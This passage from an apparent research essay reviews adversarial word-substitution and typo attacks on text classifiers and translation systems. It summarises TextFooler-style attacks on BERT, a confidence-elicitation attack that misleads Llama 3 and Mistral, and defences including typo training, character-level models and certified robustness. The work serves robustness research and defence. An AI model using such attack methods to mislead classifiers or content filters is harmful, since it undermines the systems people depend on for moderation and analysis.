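Multiplying the chances that each substitution is valid is correct only if those chances are independent. They probably aren't, because some reviews consist of common words with many close synonyms and others don't. A two-word attack would be valid 24% of the time instead of 5.8% if valid substitutions always occurred together, and 0% of the time if they never did.

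Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their estimate is more likely too high than too low, partly because every attack except PWWS looks for the mildest replacement at the last step, so the earlier replacements must be worse than average. This is right for attacks of a given length, because multiplying one high and several low chances gives less than multiplying the same number of average ones. But the argument doesn't apply to one-word attacks, since their only replacement is also the last.

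Suppose that half of all attacks change one word and half change four, and that 42% of last replacements are valid but only 12% of earlier ones are. The average over all replacements is (2 × 42 + 3 × 12) / 5 = 24%, from which the formula estimates that 12% of attacks are valid. The correct figure is 21%, because 42% of the one-word attacks are valid and almost none of the four-word attacks are. The estimate could therefore also be too low.

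The error probably isn't large enough to overturn the conclusion. In the same Yelp training data, only 26% of the TextFooler attacks changed one or two words, and for news only 11% did. Even if all of those were valid, most attacks would still depend on three or more substitutions, and raters rejected three quarters of TextFooler's substitutions.

The other reason is that readers should be less willing to accept a text with several changes, even if they would accept each change alone. Earlier ratings of whole passages don't support this. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes to a passage preserved its meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above the neutral point of 3. Hauser's raters gave single TextFooler substitutions an average of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 7,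 below the neutral point of 4. Relative to the neutral point, whole passages with several changes were therefore rated higher than single substitutions. Raters may overlook changes in a long passage, or highlighting a word in a short excerpt may make them too strict. The studies also used different texts, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

### What happens under stricter limits?

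Morris and colleagues used human ratings to find out how similar two words and two texts must be before people agree that the meaning is unchanged. They arrived at a minimum cosine of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for texts. The version of TextFooler that they had tested required only 0.5 for words. They then ran the program again with the new limits and a grammar checker. The attack success rates against BERT were:

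| Reviews | Original limits | Stricter limits | Stricter limits without the one on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |

With the stricter limits, average ratings of meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, where 4 means "agree". People also found it harder to tell the altered MR sentences from real ones. They were right 59% of the time, down from 69%, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

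The limit on words accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success. For IMDB, removing it made the attack as successful as before, even though the limit on whole texts still applied. This is probably because replacing one word barely changes the vector of a 215-word review, however badly the new word fits.

Hauser and colleagues found a similar effect with a much milder limit. When they required every attack to keep word similarity at 0.5 or higher, success on Yelp fell from 92% to 33% for PWWS, from 93% to 50% for BERT-Attack and from 31.5% to 0.4% for BAE. TextFooler already had this limit, but they found that after each replacement it compared the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so a series of small changes could add up to a large one. Comparing with the original every time cut TextFooler's success on Yelp to 49%. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8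 for words and 0.9 for texts cut it to 11%.

These lower rates may understate BERT's weakness, because a strict limit also excludes good replacements. Hauser's raters accepted many word pairs with a similarity below the 0.90 that Morris and colleagues required. The low rates don't seem to result from a weak search. Morris and colleagues also tried the search method from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), a genetic algorithm that improves a population of altered texts over many rounds. Under the stricter limits, it succeeded on 12.0% of MR sentences, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, even though it queried the classifier about 160 times as often.

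Some of the remaining failures are plain errors by the classifier. For example, changing "film" to "films" in the MR sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's label from negative to positive, although the new sentence is still clearly negative.

### Does the meaning have to stay the same?

In an example from Ren and colleagues, PWWS changed only the rating in a film review, replacing the "1/10" in "i gave this movie 1/10" with "7". The review still complains that the film makes no sense and asks people not to watch it, so the correct label is still negative, and the classifier was wrong to switch to positive. Yet the attack is clearly invalid by the standard of Hauser and colleagues.

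Michel and colleagues require attacks on translation systems to preserve the meaning of the source text. For a sentiment classifier, an edit to the input only has to preserve the sentiment, which is a weaker requirement but fits the task better.

Most altered reviews seem to meet this requirement. In several experiments, people read original and altered texts in mixed order and labeled the sentiment of each one. They did not see the changed words highlighted or the original beside the altered version.

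| Experiment | Correct on originals | Correct on altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS, IMDB, attack on a convolutional network | 98% | 93% |
| PWWS, IMDB, attack on an LSTM | 93% | 88% |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | 91% | 85% |
| TextFooler, three collections, tested by Garg and Ramakrishnan | 90–96% | 79–83% |
| BAE with replacements only, same three collections | 90–96% | 84–85% |

The figures from Garg and Ramakrishnan allow a rough estimate of how fragile BERT is by this standard. In their experiments, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 85.3% to 30.7%, so it succeeded on 64% of the sentences that BERT had labelled correctly. If people still recognise the sentiment in 79% of the altered sentences, the lowest figure for TextFooler, then

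0.64 × 0.79 = 0.51

and about half of the sentences could be altered in a way that fools BERT but not people. This is somewhat too high, because someone who can't tell the sentiment will still guess the right one of two labels half of the time. An accuracy of 79% could mean that people recognised the sentiment in 58% of cases and guessed in the other 42%. The result would then be 0.64 × 0.58 = 0.37. Even 37% is several times the success rate that Morris and colleagues found under their stricter limits, though it is less than half of the 87% they found under the original ones.

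Other classifiers provide some further evidence that the edits usually preserved the sentiment. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT and gave them to a convolutional network and an LSTM, which labelled 84% and 85% of them correctly, compared with 89% and 90% of unaltered reviews. If the edits had usually reversed the sentiment, both networks should have made far more errors. This is weaker evidence than human labels, because classifiers can miss a real change in sentiment, as the experiments with rewritten reviews showed.

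Besides keeping the sentiment, the altered text should read naturally. TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". Some readers might guess that this is positive, but nobody writes like that, so BERT's error on it is poor evidence about ordinary reviews. The error would matter more if someone were trying to get text past an automatic filter and only needed readers to understand the gist.

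BAE changed the same sentence to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT labelled that negative too. The new sentence contains more praise than the original, so a strict rater could say that the meaning has changed, but the classifier's label is still obviously wrong. Requiring the meaning to stay the same would exclude this example, although it is better evidence of a fault than many harmless-looking synonym swaps. A fairer rule for sentiment is that people who see only the altered review find it readable and agree on its label.

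By that rule, the attacks show that BERT classifiers from around 2020 were fragile when an attacker deliberately searched for word substitutions that would mislead them. The attacks don't support a figure of 90%, and attack success rates in general don't show how often an ordinary choice of words misleads a classifier.

### Rare words

BERT makes errors partly because the attacks pick words that were rare in its training data for the task. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the words occurred in the Yelp training reviews. The median was 4,240 occurrences for the words that TextFooler replaced and 19 for their replacements. For PWWS, the medians were 5,715 and 13. BERT-Attack is an exception, as its replacements were almost as common as the original words (3,398 against 4,521).

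The replacements also tended to be words that were more common in reviews with the wrong label. Of the words that TextFooler replaced, 73% were relatively more common in reviews with the correct label, but only 45% of their replacements were. A program that only counted positive and negative words would make errors for the same reason. These results suggest that BERT still relied heavily on individual words, even though it takes context into account.

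### Do such attacks work on language models?

A language model that classifies reviews from a prompt may not have this weakness, because it doesn't learn the task from one collection of labelled reviews. Many commercial models also return only text, but TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE need probabilities to choose which words to replace.

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, make up for the missing probabilities by prompting the model to rate its own confidence. Their program requests 20 guesses at the sentiment of a sentence and then a confidence level for each guess, from "lowest" to "highest". It converts the levels into points and uses each label's share of the points as an approximate probability. It then tries replacing up to five randomly chosen words, taking candidates from the same kind of adjusted word vectors that TextFooler uses, and keeps each replacement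 that lowers the model's confidence in its answer.

On film reviews from SST-2, the attack succeeded on 19.7% of the sentences that Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) had labelled correctly, which lowered its accuracy from 90.6% to 72.7%. For Mistral (7 billion parameters), the attack succeeded on 17.9%. Three existing attacks that use only the predicted label succeeded on 2% to 10% of the sentences for Llama and 4% to 16% for Mistral.

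These rates are far below the 87% that TextFooler achieved against BERT on MR, but most of the gap could come from the weaker search used on the language models rather than from greater robustness. TextFooler ranks words by influence and isn't limited to five replacements. When Jin and colleagues made it choose words at random, its success rate against BERT on MR fell to (86.0 − 68.3) / 86.0 = 21%, almost the same as the rate for Llama.

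The doubts about validity also apply here, because Formento and colleagues required the same minimum text similarity as TextFooler. In one example, the attack changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama changed its label from positive to negative. "Blithely" suggests carelessness, so the new label is not clearly wrong.

Formento and colleagues did not run TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack or BAE, so their results don't show whether attacks built for BERT still work. Their two models are also small and date from 2024. Other recent work still targets BERT. For example, *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) adapts TextFooler to tweets and ranks words using gradients instead of deletions. Testing the original TextFooler on a newer model would not require a new method, at least for open models, because anyone who runs them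 can get their label probabilities.

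## What makes a model less sensitive, and does the gain carry over to real errors?

Training on artificial typos did little to help Belinkov and Bisk's translation system with real misspellings. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, used a different mix of typos and recovered up to half of the BLEU points lost to real misspellings. The difference between the two mixes is a clue to what the first system lacked, and other remedies that make a model less sensitive can also suggest why it was sensitive before. But a remedy may work only on the noise it was designed for, or make the model worse on clean text, so its results on real errors and clean input matter too.

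### Training on a mix of typos

Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of the words in their training text unchanged. Each of the others had a 10% share of one of four typos: a missing letter, an extra letter, a wrong letter or two swapped neighbours. The program made new typos on every pass through the text, so the system couldn't memorise a fixed list of wrong forms. For the test, the team inserted real misspellings into TED talks and translated them into English with a Transformer that computes word vectors from letters. The BLEU scores were:

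| Source language | Words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

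At the highest noise rates, training with typos recovered 50% of the lost points in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

At the lowest rates, which are closest to what people write, only French gained more than a quarter of a point. The German system became less sensitive, losing 0.58 points to misspellings instead of 1.47, but it also scored lower on clean text, which cancelled most of the benefit.

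Missing letters were the most useful kind of typo to train on. Without them, the German score at the highest noise rate fell from 23.34 to 14.96, while leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.27 points. This probably explains much of Belinkov and Bisk's failure, because their rules never removed or added a letter, and about a third of the real German errors they sampled were missing letters. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions also train the network to tolerate letters in unexpected positions. Training on only one kind of typo worked much less well than training on the full mix, but the single-typo systems were also trained on fewer typos (10% of words instead of 40%), so the mix's advantage may come partly from quantity.

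On the Reddit comments of MTNT, training on typos made no clear difference. The score fell by 0.5 points for English–French and rose by 0.5 for French–English. A large gain was unlikely because the English comments have only about two spelling errors per 100 words. Many of the unusual spellings are deliberate short forms, such as "catho" for "catholique", and single-letter typos don't prepare a system for those.

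Xu, Aw and colleagues did improve results on MTNT in *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations* (2021). They replaced about 10% of the source words in training with entries from a list of 10,000 made-up words, and trained an additional layer to undo the effect on the surrounding words' vectors. The French–English score on MTNT rose from 25.2 to 26.5, but scores on two news test sets also rose, by 1.0 and 1.4 points, so the system translated better overall but was not clearly less sensitive. On Chinese social media posts the gain was 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 on news, which is better evidence of a benefit specific to noisy text. However, the team had no separate development set for social media and reported the best results on the test sets, which tends to inflate them.

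Training on real Reddit comments had a much larger effect, raising the score of one system in the same comparison from 25.0 to 35.1 on MTNT. This is further evidence that the difficulty of these comments comes more from vocabulary and style than from spelling.

### Making the encoder ignore small changes

Karpukhin and colleagues changed only the training text. Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, also changed what the network learns to do. They had found that replacing one word per sentence with a synonym changed 70% of a Chinese–English system's translations. Their method, adversarial stability training, pairs each source sentence x with a perturbed version x′ and combines three losses:

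total = L_true + α L_inv + β L_noisy

- **L_true** = −log P(y | x) is the ordinary training loss. It is low when the system gives the reference translation y a high probability.
- **L_noisy** = −log P(y | x′) is the same loss for the perturbed sentence, with the translation unchanged.
- **L_inv** = −log D(H) − log(1 − D(H′)) compares the encoder's outputs for the two sentences, H and H′. D is a second network's estimate of the probability that an output came from a clean sentence.

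The second network, called the discriminator, learns to minimize L_inv by telling the two outputs apart, while the encoder learns to maximize it by producing outputs that the discriminator can't distinguish. Cheng and colleagues set both α and β to 1.

They tried two kinds of perturbation. One adds small random numbers to every word vector. The other replaces a fifth of the words, choosing each replacement with probability proportional to e raised to the cosine between its vector and the original's. They intended this to favour similar words, but a word with a cosine of 1 is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a cosine of 0. With tens of thousands of candidates, most replacements must be unrelated to the original, unless the program also limited the candidates.

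The table gives the results for Chinese–English. The last three columns show ROBUST after changes to five words or word pairs per sentence. These values are calculated from the published BLEU scores.

| Training | Clean BLEU | Words replaced | Words deleted | Neighbouring words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.38 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| With replaced words | 43.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
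| With altered vectors | 44.44 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Training with replaced words made the system much less sensitive to replaced words but only slightly less sensitive to the other changes. Training with altered vectors produced the best translations but hardly reduced sensitivity.

The test is also flawed because replacing or deleting five words usually changes what a sentence means, so a system scores well by guessing the original sentence instead of translating the altered one.

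Cheng and colleagues measured each loss's contribution only on clean text. Adding L_noisy to the ordinary loss gained 1.55 points, and adding L_inv as well gained another 0.64. These figures don't show which of the two losses reduces sensitivity. The team left natural errors to future work.

### Reading characters, bytes or pictures

If typos do harm mainly by breaking words into unfamiliar subwords, a network that doesn't read subwords should suffer less. Libovický and colleagues tested this in *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?* (2021), with systems trained on more than 100 million sentence pairs. These are the English–Czech results on news, using chrF on a 0–100 scale and simulated typos:

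| System reads | System writes | Clean chrF | chrF with typos | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords | Subwords | 58.5 | 43.6 | 75% |
| Subwords | Characters | 57.0 | 43.6 | 76% |
| Characters | Characters | 56.3 | 49.3 | 88% |
| Characters, combined into longer units | Characters | 56.8 | 49.7 | 88% |

In the second row, a system that reads subwords but writes characters is about as sensitive as one that uses subwords throughout, so the benefit comes from how the system reads the source. English–German shows the same pattern. On clean news, however, the systems that read characters scored 2 to 4 BLEU points lower than the subword systems.

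That loss can be avoided. *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (Edman, Sarti and colleagues, 2023) compared ByT5, a byte-level model pretrained on text in many languages, with mT5, its subword counterpart. After further training on 4.5 million German–English sentence pairs, the large ByT5 model scored 62.7 on a variant of chrF and mT5 scored 61.5. But ByT5 translated only 1.2 sentences per second, compared with 6.2 for mT5.

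Edman and colleagues replaced names with random strings of letters. With only 400 training examples, ByT5 copied 91% of the strings correctly and mT5 copied 25%. The study did not test typos, and a misspelled word shouldn't be copied, so copying well doesn't guarantee good translations of misspelled text.

*ByT5* (2021) tested the effect of noise on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting 10% of all characters lowered accuracy by 18.3 points for mT5 and 11.4 for ByT5. Random capitalization lowered it by 19.2 points for mT5 and 5.9 for ByT5. This noise is artificial and far heavier than ordinary typing errors. Speed may become less of an obstacle for byte-level models, since *MrT5* (2024) cites newer ones that scale more efficiently than subword models.

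Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, went further and gave the network images of the text. Their program renders each sentence as a greyscale image and cuts it into overlapping vertical slices. A small image-processing layer turns each slice into a vector, and an ordinary Transformer translates from these vectors. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look the same in the image, so replacing one with the other in Russian sentences barely affected this system, while the subword system's score fell towards 0. In one German test with scrambled letters, the visual system scored 25.9 BLEU and the subword system 1.9.

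Very little of this advantage appeared on real text. On French Reddit comments, the visual system scored 26.3 and the subword system 26.4. On German comments, the visual system led by 2.2 points, but it had already led by 1.5 on clean TED talks. The visual system took 1.2 to 3.9 times as long to train as the subword system, depending on how much the slices overlapped.

Randomised subword segmentation also helped with artificial misspellings but not consistently with user-generated text. The fragmentation of words therefore explains much of the damage from artificial typos, but removing it doesn't teach a system what slang means.

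### Recognising words before classifying the review

For sentiment analysis, Pruthi and colleagues put a second network in front of the classifier to correct misspelled words. The network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, and it uses the whole sentence to predict the correct words. The team trained it on film reviews with artificial typos.

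The recogniser knows 10,000 words, so it needs a rule for the rest. It can pass an unknown word on unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or consult a second recogniser trained on a larger collection of reviews. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews when a search chooses the most damaging typos:

| Defence | No typo | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
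| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser with second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Training on random typos made BERT more vulnerable, although similar training had helped Karpukhin's translation system. The results are compatible because the translation system was tested on errors from a fixed list, while BERT was tested using a search for typos it hadn't learned to handle. Pruthi and colleagues found that their retrained classifiers didn't generalise to typos in new words.

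The best defence was not the most accurate recogniser. With the second recogniser, 6.9% of the words were wrong, compared with 10.6% with the neutral word. But the neutral word leaves an attacker fewer options. Pruthi and colleagues measure this as

number of different outputs / number of different typos tried

and call it the recogniser's sensitivity, a narrower meaning than elsewhere. If 200 misspellings of a word lead to 20 different outputs, the value is 10%. For BERT, it averaged 11.3% with the neutral word, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged.

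Swapping a word's inner letters doesn't change the input the recogniser receives, so this kind of typo doesn't affect the neutral-word version. Its accuracy stayed at 88.3% after one or two swaps. However, "trial" and "trail" also give the recogniser the same input, so it can only distinguish them by context.

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word is also riskier in other tasks. When BERT had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, this replacement lowered its accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser changed correctly spelled names. In translation, the replacement would delete those names from the source. Pruthi and colleagues tested only artificial typos, so their results don't show how much the recogniser would help with customers' real misspellings.

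### What a certificate guarantees

Except for those inner-letter swaps, a good result under attack shows only that one search failed. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) sought to prove that no permitted substitution could make a classifier mislabel a review. For each word, they allowed up to eight near neighbours from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, and excluded replacements that made the text much less probable according to a language model. Any number of words can change at once, so the median IMDB review has about 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to try.

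Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates with ranges instead of single versions. Suppose "great" has the vector (0.9, 0.2), and its permitted replacements are "wonderful" at (0.7, 0.5) and "tremendous" at (0.4, 0.3). The first number then lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. If the classifier computes

score = 2 × first number − second number

the score can't be lower than 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. If a positive score means a positive review, the label is safe for all three words. A real network passes such ranges through every layer and obtains a range for the final score.

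The bound is lower than any actual word's score because no word combines 0.4 with 0.5. The lowest actual score is 0.5, for "tremendous". If the rest of the review contributed −0.4, the total bound would be −0.1 and the method could not certify the review, even though every permitted version would score at least 0.1.

In an ordinary network, this slack grows until the bounds are useless. Jia and colleagues therefore train the classifier to make the bounds tight as well as to get the labels right:

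training loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

where κ sets the importance of the worst case. They begin with narrow ranges and widen them during training. For a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews, the results were:

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random permitted substitutions | 0.3% | 35.2% |
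| Certified | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures in each row. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because a certificate may fail to cover a review that is safe, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an attack may miss a substitution that works. For the network trained on random substitutions, the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. For the one with certified training, only 8 of the 1,000 reviews remain undecided. Certifying all 1,000 took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

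Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Eight more errors per 100 ordinary reviews is a serious drawback for a company that rarely faces deliberate attacks.

The guarantee covers only the permitted substitutions, not typos, added words or synonyms outside the list. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) extends the approach to character substitutions. A certificate also doesn't prove that the permitted words preserve the sentiment, and if one of them reverses it, the model is guaranteed to misclassify the changed sentence. Jia and colleagues considered giving linked neighbours the same vector, but the links formed a chain of 19,122 words that included both "good" and "terrible". The certificate permits only one step along such a chain, but human raters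 rejected many substitutions from similar lists, so some of those steps probably change the meaning too.

### Do large pretrained models still benefit?

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds loosen exponentially as layers are added to a network, and that they are too loose to certify anything for BERT. Its own method certifies 76.5% of IMDB reviews. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes certification that works with any classifier. One such method, SAFER, takes a vote over many randomly reworded copies of a text, but in the 2022 comparison its accuracy on clean text fell from 96% to as low as 82% as its robustness increased. For translation, Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could guarantee anything useful.

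Training on grammatical errors helped the pretrained translation models that Issam and colleagues tested. But the errors were artificial and of the same kinds in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain carries over to real mistakes.

There is little published evidence on whether any of these methods would help the large language models of 2025 and 2026, and for ordinary typos there may be little left to gain. GPT-3.5's estimated loss at a realistic typo rate was only about 0.1 COMET points, so a method that lowered its score on clean text by 0.2 points would do more harm than good. There is more room for improvement against deliberate attacks, since word substitutions still made Llama 3 mislabel a fifth of the film reviews it had labelled correctly.
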